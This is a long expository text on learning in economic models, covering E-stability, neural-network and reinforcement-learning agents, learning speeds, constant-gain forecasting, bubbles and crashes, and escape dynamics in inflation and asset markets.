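Ashwin, Beaudry and Ellison (2024), in *Neural Network Learning for Nonlinear Economies*, tested whether a neural network, which can approximate almost any relationship, gets around these limits. In their model economy, agents forecast inflation with a small network and update it by gradient descent with a gain of 1/t. The method from the theory of least squares still works. Ashwin and colleagues derive a differential equation for the network's parameters and check whether it pulls them back to their equilibrium values.

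In their model the central bank ignores inflation inside a target range and reacts strongly outside it, so the feedback slope depends on where inflation is. With their illustrative parameter values, a one-point rise in expected inflation raises actual inflation by 2 points inside the range and by only a third of a point outside it. Beliefs diverge inside the range and converge outside it, and the outcome depends on how long the economy stays in each zone.

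That in turn depends on how persistent the shocks are. For these values, the formulas imply that agents can learn the equilibrium in which inflation moves in and out of the range only if the chance of a shock staying the same from one period to the next is below about 0.29. This condition is demanding, because shocks that persistent last only 1.4 periods on average. When persistence is much higher, the network's parameters move to another equilibrium, in which inflation is always outside the range. The equilibrium that the policy was presumably meant to produce still exists, but the agents don't learn it.

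Ashwin and colleagues then simulated a richer economy with a 32-node network, which they retrained on long simulated histories until it settled. They checked that its remaining forecast errors were unpredictable, so it had reached a rational expectations equilibrium, not just the best version of a wrong model. Inflation stayed mostly within the range when output depended moderately on its own past, but spent most of its time near one of two resting points outside the range when the dependence was strong. When they imposed a floor of zero on the interest rate in an otherwise standard model, the network did not settle. Each round of updating made its forecasts more pessimistic whenever the floor might bind in future.

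### A household trained by reinforcement

One experiment suggests that reinforcement learners can reach equilibria that least-squares learners cannot. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Monetary Model*, Chen, Joseph and colleagues (2023) trained an artificial household in an economy with two possible steady states for inflation, one at the central bank's target of about 4 percent a year and one at about half a percent. Monetary policy is "active" if the central bank raises interest rates by more than any rise in inflation. Fiscal policy is "passive" if taxes rise enough with government debt to keep the debt under control. Least-squares learners reach a steady state only if one of the two policies is active and the other passive.

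The household knew nothing about the economy. In each period it chose how much to spend, how many bonds to hold and how long to work, and received a reward that depended on its consumption, money holdings and hours. It learned with soft actor-critic, an algorithm that trains one neural network to choose actions and another to estimate their long-run value. Training usually took 2.5 million steps, divided into episodes that started from random points around the steady state under study. After every 10,000 steps, Chen and colleagues ran ten test episodes and recorded how far the household ended from the steady state.

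| Monetary policy | Fiscal policy | Least-squares learning | Reinforcement learning | Average error in the trained household's money holdings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Passive | Converges | Converges | 0.1% |
| Active | Active | Fails | Converges | 0.1% |
| Passive | Passive | Fails | Converges, less precisely | 11.6% |
| Passive | Active | Converges | Converges, less precisely | 7.4% |

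The household learned to behave as the steady state requires in all four cases. Under passive monetary policy, it missed an inflation rate of 0.14 percent a quarter by about a hundredth of a percentage point. This caused errors in money holdings that look large but reduce the household's reward very little. Chen and colleagues say the household succeeds because it maximises its long-run reward over all the situations it meets. A least-squares learner, by contrast, has a fixed decision rule and revises only its forecasts, so the local dynamics carry it away from an unstable steady state.

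However, the experiment did not test E-stability, which concerns an economy that keeps running while people learn. Each episode ended when the household's reward stopped changing or after a maximum number of steps, and the next one began near the steady state again. In a regime where small errors grow over time, these restarts keep the errors from growing very far. The experiment also switched off the random shocks.

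The bigger limitation is that there was only one household. Inflation in the model equals the household's spending divided by output, so the household alone set the price level. The rules of its environment stayed fixed during training, and no other learner was changing its behaviour at the same time. In a market with many learning traders, each trader's environment changes as the others learn. Chen and colleagues leave economies with several learning agents for later work, describing them as considerably more complex.

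Kuriksha (2021), in *An Economy of Neural Networks*, criticised an earlier version of the experiment on similar grounds and added that the learning is too slow to describe how people learn. If a step is a quarter of a year, 2.5 million steps are 625,000 years. This objection is weaker for software, which can train in a simulator before it enters a market. But the simulator would have to reproduce the other traders' behaviour, including how they will learn.

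Kuriksha's own model has a population of neural-network savers, each learning from its own history of income and spending. Many never learn to save sensibly. Some save nothing and others save far too much, and these mistakes leave them about as badly off as losing a tenth of their consumption would. Interest rates and wages are constant and the savers know them, so the failures come from the difficulty of learning a good rule from limited experience, not from expectations feedback. A kind of learner that succeeds with millions of well-chosen trials can therefore fail when it has only a lifetime of ordinary experience.

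Rawat (2026) reports in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that guarantees of reaching the best policy exist only for "tabular" problems, which are small enough for the learner to store a separate value for every situation and action. Larger systems are sensitive to their settings and can settle on a poor policy without any sign of failure. So for deep reinforcement learners, E-stability is at most a guide to where convergence is likely to fail, and researchers have to run simulations to find out whether a particular population converges.

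### Groups that learn at different speeds

Mixed populations are easier to analyse if all the agents are forecasters. Suppose a market has two groups that see the same prices but influence them differently:

price = constant + α₁ × (forecast of group 1) + α₂ × (forecast of group 2) + noise

A group's slope depends on both its size and how strongly its members act on their forecasts. Each group moves its forecast towards the actual price at a speed equal to its gain relative to the other group's. If one group uses a gain of 2/t and the other 1/t, the first learns twice as fast.

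Honkapohja and Mitra show that if both groups learn at the same speed in the long run, convergence depends only on the total α₁ + α₂. Learning converges if this total is below one, even if the groups start with different beliefs and some agents skip updates at random. Both groups are forecasting the same price, so the difference between their forecasts disappears and they eventually act as one group with the combined slope.

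Lasting differences in learning speed can change this result, but not if every group's forecast moves the price in the same direction. If the slopes are all positive and add up to less than one, the price is always closer to equilibrium than the most mistaken group's forecast, so that forecast moves back towards equilibrium however fast the group learns. If the slopes are all negative, a population that on balance expects too high a price produces one that is too low, which corrects the error at any combination of speeds. Honkapohja and Mitra prove the result for any number of groups, whether the groups use least squares or gradient learning.

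Fast learners speed up a slow market only modestly, though. Suppose that each half of the traders in the asset market has a slope of 10/21, and that one half learns ten times as fast as the other. The market then corrects a shared mistake about 1.8 times as fast as it would if everyone learned at the slower rate. Even if the fast half adjusted instantly, the correction would be only 1.9 times as fast, because the fast traders would be correctly forecasting a price that the slow traders' mistaken forecasts still distort.

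### When the brake learns too slowly

The danger arises when groups push in opposite directions. Imagine a grain market with merchants, who order more in advance when they expect a high price, and farmers, who plant more. The merchants' forecasts move the price with a slope of 3 and the farmers' with a slope of −2.5:

price = 30 + 3 × (merchants' forecast) − 2.5 × (farmers' forecast) + noise

The total slope is 0.5 and the equilibrium is again 60. If everyone forecasts 70, the average price is 65, which is half as far from equilibrium as the forecast. But if only the merchants forecast 70 while the farmers stay at 60, the price is 90. The merchants see a price far above their forecast and raise the forecast further. This stops only once the farmers also expect a higher price and plant more.

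The equations for the gaps between each group's forecast and 60 show how quickly the farmers have to react:

change in merchants' gap = merchants' speed × (2 × merchants' gap − 2.5 × farmers' gap)

change in farmers' gap = farmers' speed × (3 × merchants' gap − 3.5 × farmers' gap)

The 2 is the merchants' slope of 3 less 1, and the −3.5 is the farmers' slope of −2.5 less 1. A pair of equations like this is stable under two conditions. One is that the total slope is below one, which holds here. The other is that the groups' effects on their own errors, weighted by their speeds, add up to a negative number:

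2 × merchants' speed − 3.5 × farmers' speed < 0

The market is therefore stable as long as the merchants learn less than 1.75 times as fast as the farmers. The table shows what happens at different speeds if both groups start with the same error and there is no noise.

| Merchants' speed, if the farmers' speed is 1 | What happens to the forecasts |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | They converge, but halving the error eventually takes about 770 times as much data |
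| 1 | They converge, and halving the error takes 4 times as much data |
| 1.5 | They converge in shrinking swings, which halve with 16 times as much data |
| 1.75 | They swing around 60 for ever |
| 2 | They swing around 60, and each full swing is about five times as large as the last |
| 3 | They pass through 60 once and then keep moving away |

If the merchants learn twice as fast and everyone forecasts 70 at the 100th price, both forecasts fall to near 37 by about the 2,600th price and then rise to near 111 by about the 66,000th. The swings are slow because both gains shrink as data accumulates. An observer would see what looks like a slow correction for thousands of prices, and then an overshoot.

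An analyst who measured this market while the two groups agreed would find a slope of 0.5 and conclude that it was stable, even though the merchants alone would make it unstable. Honkapohja and Mitra show that with two groups, learning converges at any combination of speeds if each group's own slope and the total slope are below one.

With three or more groups, it is no longer enough for each slope and the total to be below one. For example, two groups might have slopes of 0.8 each and a third a slope of −1.5. The total is only 0.1, but if the third group learns slowly, the other two act like a single group with a slope of 1.6. Kolyuzhnov (2008), in *Economic Dynamics Under Heterogeneous Learning*, found the exact condition for a one-price market, which is essentially that no collection of groups may have slopes that add up to more than one. The largest such sum is that of all the positive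 slopes, so a market with a total slope below one is stable at every combination of learning speeds if and only if its positive slopes add up to no more than one.

This is a stricter test than E-stability because it doesn't count the stabilizing effect of groups that push against the price. It also requires knowing each group's influence, which is hard to estimate in a real market. Kolyuzhnov shows that even if the signs of the slopes are unknown, a market is stable as long as their absolute values sum to less than one.

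In many other machine-learning systems, several programs each follow the gradient of their own objective. *Convergence Analysis of Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games* shows that unequal learning rates in such systems can change both the path of learning and the equilibrium the programs reach. In a market, each owner picks a learning rate or retraining schedule to suit its own forecasts, and has no reason to consider how that choice compares with everyone else's.

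In Honkapohja and Mitra's model of monetary policy, stability can depend heavily on how fast the central bank learns relative to the private sector. Learning by households and firms tends to destabilise the economy, and the bank has to counteract this by setting interest rates according to its own forecasts, which it also has to learn. If the bank learns about as fast as the private sector, even a weak reaction to its forecasts is enough. If it learns half as fast, the strength of its reaction has to be between 2 and 11.6 on the paper's scale. At a fifth of the private sector's speed, only values from 10.8 to 11.6 work, and at a tenth, no value works.

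## What happens when agents never stop learning?

The convergence theorem covers learners whose gain shrinks until their beliefs settle. Evans and Honkapohja (1993), in *Adaptive Forecasts, Hysteresis, and Endogenous Fluctuations*, point out that a shrinking gain suits only agents who are confident that the average they are estimating never changes.

Agents who expect the economy to change can model how it is changing and estimate that as well, but then they need to know what form the change will take. They can instead keep the gain constant, which doesn't require that knowledge. Evans and Honkapohja choose the constant gain because it seems more robust. An owner who refits a model on only the newest data is using the extreme case, a gain close to one.

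Evans and McGough simulate a crop market in which the government unexpectedly imposes a 50 percent sales tax. Farmers plant less and the price jumps. The farmers forecast the price using a constant and a cost variable, and they misread the jump as the price becoming more sensitive to costs. This makes them cut supply further, and the price overshoots. As new data arrive, the farmers soon correct the mistake and raise their estimate of the constant, and the price settles around its new equilibrium.

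The cost of a constant gain is lasting noise in beliefs, and its size depends on the feedback slope.

### When a constant gain is stable

Take the one-price market in which agents forecast with a single number. Suppose that the forecast is above the equilibrium by some gap. The price is then on average α × gap above the equilibrium, so the forecast is too high by (1 − α) × gap. The agents correct a fraction γ of that error, and the noise in the price adds an error of its own:

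new gap = [1 − γ(1 − α)] × old gap + γ × noise

Learning is stable if the number in square brackets lies between −1 and 1, which means that

0 < γ(1 − α) < 2

If γ(1 − α) is between zero and one, the gap shrinks smoothly. If it is exactly one, the gap disappears in a single period, apart from the noise. Between one and two, beliefs overshoot the equilibrium each period, but by less and less. Above two, the swings grow. If α is above one, γ(1 − α) is negative and the gap grows whatever the gain.

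Evans and McGough write the same condition as a range for the slope α, which has to lie between 1 − 2/γ and 1, where γ is the gain. This range combines two conditions that economists had long known separately. As the gain approaches zero, the lower limit falls towards minus infinity, leaving only the E-stability condition that α is below one. At a gain of one, agents forecast that the last price will repeat, and α has to lie between −1 and 1, which is the classic condition for a cobweb market where farmers forecast the same way.

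For gains in between, a steep negative slope limits how fast agents can learn without destabilizing the market. At a slope of −2, the gain must stay below 2/3. At −5, which passes the E-stability test, it must stay below 1/3. A crop market can therefore be stable for years and become unstable when its forecasters shorten their memories, which raises the gain, even if demand and supply don't change.

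### How far beliefs wander

Within the stable range, each period shrinks the variance of beliefs by the square of the number in square brackets and adds γ² times the noise variance. In the long run the two effects balance, which gives

variance of beliefs = γ × noise variance ÷ [(1 − α) × (2 − γ(1 − α))]

The table applies this to the two example markets. Half-life is the number of periods it takes a gap to halve, and wandering is the standard deviation of beliefs divided by the standard deviation of the noise.

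| Gain | Asset market (+20/21): half-life | Asset market: wandering | Crop market (−20/21): half-life | Crop market: wandering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1,455 | 0.32 | 35 | 0.05 |
| 0.05 | 291 | 0.73 | 7 | 0.12 |
| 0.2 | 72 | 1.45 | 1.4 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 14 | 3.28 | 14 | 3.28 |

At a gain of 0.05, beliefs in the asset market wander about six times as far as in the crop market. Forecasters in both markets react to each shock by the same amount, but the asset market pulls beliefs back only weakly, so the effects of many shocks pile up. At a gain of one, beliefs wander equally far in both markets because the two markets' slopes are equal in size.

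The table also shows that agents with a constant gain adapt faster when the equilibrium changes. If it changes after agents have seen 500 prices, a crop-market learner that averages every price it has seen needs about 210 more periods to close half the gap to the new equilibrium, while one with a constant gain of 0.05 needs 7. In the asset market, the averaging learner needs about a billion periods and the constant-gain learner needs 291.

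Beliefs wander widely when the slope is closer to one. If a share has a daily slope of 0.9998 and everyone forecasts with a gain of 0.05, the standard deviation of beliefs is about 11 times that of the daily noise, and any gap takes more than 250 years to halve. Evans reports the same tendency in simulations of a simple asset market with dividends, where the excess volatility of the price increases with the gain and as the slope approaches one.

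Beliefs that wander in this way still stay near the equilibrium. With the noise of the Amsterdam experiment and a gain of 0.05, the asset forecasters' beliefs have a standard deviation of 0.36 and are between about 59.3 and 60.7 for 95 percent of the time. Shocks alone would have to push them about 28 standard deviations to reach 70, which in practice never happens because the pull back towards 60 grows in proportion to the gap. Beliefs can leave only if this pull weakens or reverses as they move away, for example because there is a second equilibrium or because agents are also learning a coefficient that alters the feedback. In such models, a constant gain can cause recurrent escapes, as in QuantEcon's *Adaptive Agents in an Overlapping Generations Monetary Economy*, and frequent extreme prices, as in Benhabib and Dave's *Learning, Large Deviations and Rare Events* (2011).

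### Who pays for the wandering

The wandering hardly hurts the forecasters who cause it, as long as feedback is positive. Their average squared error is

noise variance × 2 ÷ (2 − γ(1 − α))

At a gain of 0.05, the variance of the asset price is 48 percent higher than if everyone forecast 60, but squared forecast errors are only 0.1 percent higher. If everyone uses the last price as their forecast, the variance is almost 11 times as high, but squared errors are only 2.4 percent higher. In the crop market, using the last price as the forecast makes squared errors 42 times as large.

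Asset forecasters who measure only their own accuracy will therefore see little reason to lower their gain, while crop forecasters will quickly find that theirs is too high. The cost in the asset market falls mainly on people who have to buy or sell when the price is far from 60.

### What gains do real forecasters use?

Economists infer the gain people use by finding the value that best reproduces their survey forecasts. Branch and Evans compared several learning rules in *A Simple Recursive Forecasting Model* and found that a constant gain forecast well and best fit the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly survey of US economic forecasters.

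A single best-fitting gain hides large differences between forecasters. *Heterogeneity in Individual Expectations, Sentiment, and Constant-Gain Learning* (Cole and Milani, 2020) estimated a separate gain for each of 204 forecasters who took part in the survey for at least ten quarters between 1968 and 2016. The average gain rose to between 0.03 and 0.05 at times in the 1970s and 1980s, when inflation was high and unstable, and later settled at around 0.015. In many quarters, some forecasters barely reacted to new data while others had gains of 0.1 or more.

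Cole and Milani suggest reading the gain as the probability that a forecaster assigns to a structural break. On that reading, forecasters in the earlier period expected a break every five to eight years, and later forecasters expected one about every 17 years.

The gain may also change from one quarter to the next. *Expectations, Learning Gains, and Forecast Errors* (Milani, 2025) uses survey data from 1968 to 2025 and lets the gain depend on the size of the previous error. For inflation, the gain was just under 0.1 after small errors and higher after large ones, especially when forecasters had overestimated inflation. For output, it was between 0.07 and 0.13 after small errors and generally rose with error size, though the estimates for the largest errors are uncertain. For interest rates, it was much larger and roughly constant.

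These figures exceed the 0.01 to 0.05 typical of models of the whole economy, partly because Milani assumes that forecasters learn only an average, while in those models they also learn how variables affect each other. A gain is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the forecasting formula, and also the time between observations. With a gain of 0.05, an observation's weight takes over three years to halve in quarterly data, but under three weeks in daily trading data.

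A gain that rises after large errors can make stability depend on the size of the shock. In a crop market with a slope of −10, for example, the gain has to stay below 0.18 for the market to be stable. If forecasters use 0.1 in calm periods and 0.25 after a large error, small disturbances disappear almost at once, but a large one pushes the gain over the limit, and the swings then grow and keep the gain high. Tests that used only small shocks would not reveal this instability.

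### How an agent would choose its gain

The best gain depends on how much really changes. Evans and Ramey argue in *Adaptive Expectations, Underparameterization and the Lucas Critique* that the one-number rule with a well-tuned gain is reasonable for forecasters who do not know the true process.

The simplest case is an equilibrium price that moves by a random step each period and never moves back. Minimising the forecast error then gives

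γ² = [1 − γ(1 − α)] × (variance of the steps ÷ variance of the noise)

When the best gain is small, it is close to the standard deviation of the steps divided by that of the noise. For example, a gain of 0.05 is best if the typical step is about a twentieth of the typical noise. If everyone uses the best gain, the forecast errors contain no exploitable pattern, and no other shared gain would make them smaller. So when changes are permanent, agents who tune their gains for themselves also choose the gain that is best for the market as a whole.

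But some of the movement in prices comes from other agents' learning. Cho and Kasa (2016), in *Gresham's Law of Model Averaging*, stress that the best gain depends on how volatile prices are, and that this volatility depends on the gains agents use. They credit Evans and Honkapohja's 1993 paper with treating the choice of gain as a Nash equilibrium.

Suppose nothing changes in the asset market, so the best shared gain would eventually be zero, but every trader uses a gain of 0.05. Their beliefs wander, which makes the price drift slowly around 60. A single trader has to follow this drift to forecast the price well, and the best gain for doing so is 0.048. If all the traders repeatedly switched to the gain that was best for a single trader, they would need about 14 rounds to halve their gains. In the crop market, high prices tend to be followed by low ones, so a single trader does best to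 ignore recent prices and forecast the long-run average.

### A gain that suits each trader but not the market

Even a small disturbance to the price, with a standard deviation one-twentieth that of the noise and fading by 5 percent per period, makes gains in the asset market settle at 0.05 instead of falling further. If everyone's gain is below 0.05, each trader does better with a slightly higher gain than the others, and if it is above 0.05, with a slightly lower one.

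All the traders would be better off with a lower gain. If they shared a gain of 0.01, their forecast errors would be slightly smaller, and the price variance would be about 11 percent above that of the noise instead of 53 percent. But no trader can bring this about alone. Each one sees that price movements last a long time and is right to follow them, although they last so long mainly because the other traders follow them too. The noise that one trader's reactions add to the price is negligible for that trader, but the noise from everyone's reactions combined is not.

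A firm that tunes a trading model on historical prices treats those prices as fixed and picks the gain that would have predicted them best. This test can't show what the prices would have been if all the firms had used a lower gain.

Cho and Kasa study whether agents who are unsure if the world is changing can learn that it isn't. In their asset market, dividends are persistent, and one forecaster assumes that the relationship between dividends and prices is constant while another assumes that it drifts. A decision maker weights the two forecasts by how well each has done. The relationship is in fact constant, and the forecaster who assumes this would find the equilibrium if nobody used the other forecast.

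Nevertheless, they prove that if feedback is strong enough, the weight on the drifting model approaches one in the long run, however small it was at first. When the decision maker relies on the drifting model, its revisions make the price more volatile, and the constant model can't track the changes. While it relies on the constant model, the market is calm and the drifting model does slightly worse, until a rare run of shocks moves the constant model's estimates and allows the drifting model to gain weight.

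Their simulations use a feedback strength of about 0.95, almost the same as in the asset market here. A drifting model with a gain of 0.07 raises the variance of the price by 93 percent, and one with a gain of 0.03 raises it by 42 percent. In 10,000 runs of 2,000 periods, each starting with equal weights, the model with a gain of 0.07 won about 60 percent of the time. A model that assumes much less drift and raises the variance by only 13 percent won more than 80 percent of the time. So over any realistic period the market may end up either calm or volatile, depending partly on its early shocks.

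Honkapohja, Sargent and colleagues had earlier found, in *Bayesian Model Averaging, Learning and Model Selection*, that the strength of feedback largely determines whether agents in simulations of the crop-market equation end up with the wrong model. Cho and Kasa add that even with more data, forecasters may not be able to tell whether their model is wrong. With strong feedback, beliefs return to equilibrium so slowly that their path looks almost like random drift, so a forecaster who believes in drift will rarely find statistical evidence against it.

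## Can learning alone produce booms and crashes?

In the asset market with a slope of +20/21, traders with a constant gain of 0.05 keep their forecasts between about 59.3 and 60.7 nearly all the time. Actual share prices move much further. US shares cost less than 30 times their quarterly dividend in 1932 and almost 350 times in 2000. Economists have produced swings of this kind in learning models by changing what the agents learn. In their models, investors may estimate how fast the price grows instead of its level, estimate how risky the share is, or keep switching between forecasting rules.

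### Learning how fast prices grow

The investors in Adam, Marcet and Nicolini (2016), in *Stock Market Volatility and Learning*, understand dividends perfectly but do not know how the market turns dividends into prices, so they estimate the growth rate of the price from past prices. A buyer pays the discounted value of the next price plus the next dividend. If buyers expect the next price to be today's price times some growth factor, and we leave out their adjustment for risk, today's price solves to

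price = δ × dividend growth × dividend ÷ (1 − δ × expected price growth)

Here δ is the discount factor, and a growth factor of 1.005 means growth of 0.5 percent per period.

If a share pays a constant dividend of 1 per quarter and δ is 0.98, investors who expect no price growth pay 0.98/0.02 = 49. Investors who expect growth of 0.5 percent a quarter pay 0.98/0.0151 = 64.9, which is 32 percent more. The price is this sensitive because the denominator is close to zero.

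Suppose a small shock raises expected growth from 0 to 0.5 percent. Investors then see the price rise by 32 percent, which looks like strong evidence of growth. With a gain of 0.0073, which Adam and colleagues estimate from US data, investors raise their expectation to 0.73 percent, and the price rises again. The table continues the example with no further shocks.

| Quarter | Expected growth per quarter | Price | Actual growth in the quarter |
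|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 49.0 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.50% | 64.9 | 32.5% |
| 2 | 0.73% | 76.5 | 17.8% |
| 3 | 0.86% | 84.6 | 10.6% |
| 5 | 0.97% | 93.3 | 3.7% |
| 7 | 1.00% | 95.6 | 0.6% |
| 8 | 0.99% | 95.4 | −0.3% |
| 31 | 0.66% | 72.3 | −0.8% |
| 49 | 0.50% | 64.9 | −0.5% |

The price almost doubles in seven quarters although the dividend never changes. It then needs six years to lose half of the gain.

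The boom ends because the level of the price depends on expected growth. If investors keep expecting growth of 1 percent a quarter, the price stays at about 96, and they are disappointed every quarter. The price can grow as fast as they expect only while their expectation keeps rising. In quarter 7 it grows by 0.6 percent when they expected 1 percent, so they lower their expectation and the price falls, which disappoints them further. Adam and colleagues call the first phase momentum and the second mean reversion. They prove that, under some technical conditions, both occur with any rule that revises expected growth in the direction of the last error.

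This equilibrium easily passes the E-stability test. Whatever constant rate of price growth investors expect, actual price growth equals dividend growth, so the map from believed to actual growth has a slope of zero. But E-stability assumes that beliefs change too slowly for the changes themselves to affect what agents observe, and in this model changes in beliefs directly affect price growth.

The size of that effect depends on the gain and the price-dividend ratio. If the price grows by one percentage point more than expected, investors raise expected growth by the gain times one point, which raises the next price by that amount times the price-dividend ratio. With a gain of 0.0073, each extra point of growth therefore adds 0.36 points in the next quarter at a ratio of 49, and a full point at a ratio of 137. If the gain times the equilibrium ratio is more than one, small disturbances grow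 and the equilibrium is unstable, even though it is E-stable. In the example, the gain has to stay below about 0.02 for the equilibrium to be stable. At the average US ratio of 124, the limit would be 0.008, only slightly above the estimated gain.

When the ratio is high enough for price rises to accelerate, the formula puts no limit on the price. Adam and colleagues therefore weaken the response to good news once the ratio passes 250 and rule out ratios above 500.

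### The model against US data

If investors had rational expectations, the price-dividend ratio in this model would be constant and returns would be about as volatile as dividends. From 1927 to 2012, the standard deviation of US stock returns was 11.4 percent a quarter, and that of dividend growth was 2.9 percent. Adam and colleagues chose four parameters, including the gain, to make the learning model match a list of such statistics as closely as possible. The table gives two of their estimates, both with moderate risk aversion. They fitted the second without trying to match the return on bonds.

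| Quarterly statistic | US data | Bond return included | Bond return left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of stock returns | 11.4% | 10.9% | 5.3% |
| Standard deviation of the price-dividend ratio | 62 | 68 | 40 |
| Correlation of the ratio with its last value | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Share of five-year excess returns that the ratio explains | 21% | 21% | 23% |
| Average stock return | 2.25% | 1.27% | 1.32% |
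| Average bond return | 0.15% | 0.39% | 1.09% |
| p-value of the test on all fitted statistics together | | 0.0% | 2.5% |

The first version reproduces the volatility and persistence of US share prices well, a large improvement on rational expectations. It does not reproduce the equity premium, the gap between stock and bond returns, and it fails the joint test. The second version passes the joint test at the 1 percent level, but its stock returns are only half as volatile as real ones. With very high risk aversion, the model matches every statistic separately, including the equity premium, but it fails the joint test again.

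The effect of learning also depends on what investors learn about. If they know that dividends drive the price and estimate only how strongly, volatility falls far below the level in the data. Learning about dividend growth also adds almost no volatility.

Adam and colleagues derived four restrictions that the data should satisfy if these investors' beliefs were true. Actual US data satisfied all four, but data simulated from the model often did not. In 340-quarter simulations of the version in the right-hand column, one restriction failed 85 percent of the time and another failed every time, so a careful statistician living in that economy would eventually discover that the beliefs were wrong. In the version with very high risk aversion, those two restrictions almost never failed, but another failed about half the time. It requires that past consumption growth should not help to predict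 changes in risk-adjusted price growth.

Another weakness is that investors must expect to trade with each other, although they never do because they are all identical. If they planned to hold their shares for ever, only dividends would matter to them. They would pay more than the dividends are worth to them only if they expected to sell one day. Adam and colleagues suggest that giving investors different beliefs or preferences could narrow the gap between expected and actual trading.

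### Learning how risky a share is

In Branch and Evans (2011), in *Learning about Risk and Return*, traders also estimate risk. They dislike it, so they pay less when they think that the return is hard to predict:

price = discount factor × (expected next price + expected dividend − risk aversion × perceived risk × shares in supply)

Traders estimate a price rule of the form "price = constant + c × last price". Perceived risk is their estimate of the variance of the return around its forecast, which they calculate as an average of past squared forecast errors. The two estimates use separate constant gains, which are fixed weights on new data. Random shocks hit both dividends and the supply of shares.

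The simulations use a discount factor of 0.95, and the model has two rational expectations equilibria. In the fundamental one, c is zero and the price averages 8.7 with a standard deviation of about 0.7. In the other, c is 1/0.95, or about 1.05, and the price follows a bubble that grows without limit. A belief c produces an actual coefficient of 0.95 × c². For example, a c of 0.5 produces 0.24, and a c of 1.1 produces 1.15. Learning therefore moves beliefs below 1.05 towards zero and beliefs above 1.05 further upwards, so the fundamental equilibrium is E-stable and the bubble is not.

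Traders who reach c = 1 believe that the price is a random walk, so that the best forecast of the next price is the last one. This belief produces an actual coefficient of 0.95, so close to 1 that they would need a long stretch of data to detect their error. While they hold this belief, the variance of the price is about ten times its equilibrium value.

Changes in perceived risk can take traders there. Perceived risk is about 1.39 at the fundamental equilibrium. A lasting 10 percent fall in traders' estimate of risk would raise the price by about 23 percent once price expectations had caught up.

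A bubble can therefore start in a quiet market. Small shocks mean small forecast errors, so traders lower their estimate of risk and pay more. The price drifts upwards, and traders who regress it on its last value find that high prices follow high prices, so they raise c, which strengthens the drift. If c passes 1.05, the price explodes. When Branch and Evans set every shock to zero, the price reached one and a half times its equilibrium value after 132 periods.

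The estimate of risk can also end the bubble. As the price accelerates, forecast errors become very large, perceived risk jumps, and traders want fewer shares. The price stops rising, then falls, and the fall produces more large errors. The crash continues until the price drops below a tenth of its equilibrium level, where the model assumes the supply of shares shrinks. In a run where the gain for risk was only 0.0001, perceived risk rose too slowly to stop the bubble.

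How often this happens depends on the gains. Branch and Evans kept the gain for the price rule at 0.01 and varied the gain for risk:

- At 0.001, the price stayed close to its equilibrium behaviour.
- At 0.01, it moved in slow waves but without bubbles or crashes.
- At 0.02, it looked normal for about 2,200 periods and then had three crashes and a bubble, with returns to equilibrium in between.
- At 0.04, bubbles and crashes began after about 1,600 periods and became almost permanent. The price was within three standard deviations of its equilibrium mean less than 40 percent of the time.

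Branch and Evans chose these settings to show the mechanism, not to match data. They say the bubbles come roughly once a century, which is "clearly not empirically realistic". A discount factor closer to one makes bubbles more frequent but also makes the price very noisy. In a companion paper, *Bubbles, Crashes and Risk*, they show that traders who believe the price follows a random walk can hold an estimate of risk that is exactly right for the prices this belief produces. The bubbles and crashes are stronger if traders also allow for risk that varies over time.

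### Escape dynamics

The fundamental equilibrium in this model pulls nearby beliefs back, so a bubble can start only after an unusual run of shocks pushes them far enough away. Economists call such a departure an escape. Escapes can keep happening only if the gain is constant, because they die out as a gain shrinks.

The idea comes from research on inflation. Christopher Sims, Heetaik Chung and Thomas Sargent had each simulated a government that learns about the economy, and Cho, Williams and Sargent (2002), in *Escaping Nash Inflation*, worked out the mathematics behind those simulations. In their model, the government controls inflation apart from a random error. Only unexpected inflation lowers unemployment, and people forecast the government's policy correctly, so a policy of high inflation does not reduce unemployment. The government does not know this, so it estimates the relationship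 between inflation and unemployment from past data, with a constant gain, and chooses the inflation rate that looks best under that estimate.

Normally inflation varies only because of random errors. These errors surprise people, so unemployment is low when inflation happens to be high. The government concludes that inflation reduces unemployment, so it keeps inflation high. Its beliefs agree with everything it observes, a state Cho and colleagues call a self-confirming equilibrium.

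Occasionally, a run of shocks makes the relationship between inflation and unemployment look weaker than it is, and the government cuts inflation a little. People expect the cut, so unemployment does not rise. The new data make the relationship look weaker still, so the government cuts again, and inflation soon falls to about zero. After that, only random errors remain in the data, and the government gradually rediscovers the old relationship and lets inflation rise. QuantEcon's *Adaptive Learning and Escape Dynamics* compares the sudden falls to the arrival of Paul Volcker, who brought inflation down in the early 1980s as chair of the US Federal Reserve.

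The economy has only one equilibrium, but rare runs of shocks push beliefs away from it, so someone who saw only the inflation rate might think the economy was switching between two.

Many different sequences of shocks could take beliefs a given distance from the equilibrium, but if the gain is small, one of them is much more likely than all the others, so most of these escapes follow nearly the same path. Cho and colleagues derive a differential equation for this path. The same theory implies that the average wait for an escape grows exponentially as the gain shrinks, so a modest change in the gain can turn a frequent event into one too rare to see in a lifetime.

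Branch and Evans compared several runs of their share market in which the same pair of shocks recurs every period. The quickest escape came from low dividends and a high supply of shares, each one standard deviation from its mean, which halved the price in 32 periods. High dividends with a high supply took 716 periods. They note that shocks close to zero are individually more likely than shocks of a full standard deviation, so the quickest route is not necessarily the most common one unless the gain is very small. Every trader in the model runs the same regression on the same prices, as copies of one forecasting program would, so the same shocks mislead them all.

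### Switching to the rule that worked last

Brock and Hommes (1998), in *Heterogeneous beliefs and routes to chaos in a simple asset pricing model*, take a different approach, in which the forecasting rules themselves never change. Agents learn which of them to use. The account in Hommes (2005), in *Heterogeneous Agent Models*, starts with two rules. Fundamentalists expect the price to return to its fundamental value, and they pay a research cost of 1 per period to find out what that is. Trend followers pay nothing and expect the gap between the price and the fundamental value to be 1.2 times the last gap. With interest at 10 percent per period, the price follows

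new gap = (1.2 ÷ 1.1) × (share of trend followers) × last gap

The gap grows by 9 percent per period if all traders follow the trend, and it shrinks if fewer than eleven-twelfths (about 92 percent) do.

The share of trend followers depends on recent profits. A number called the intensity of choice, written b here, measures how strongly traders respond to differences in profit:

share of trend followers = e^(b × their profit) ÷ [e^(b × their profit) + e^(b × fundamentalists' profit)]

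If b is zero, traders divide equally between the rules whatever the profits. If b is very large, almost everyone picks the rule that earned the most in the last period.

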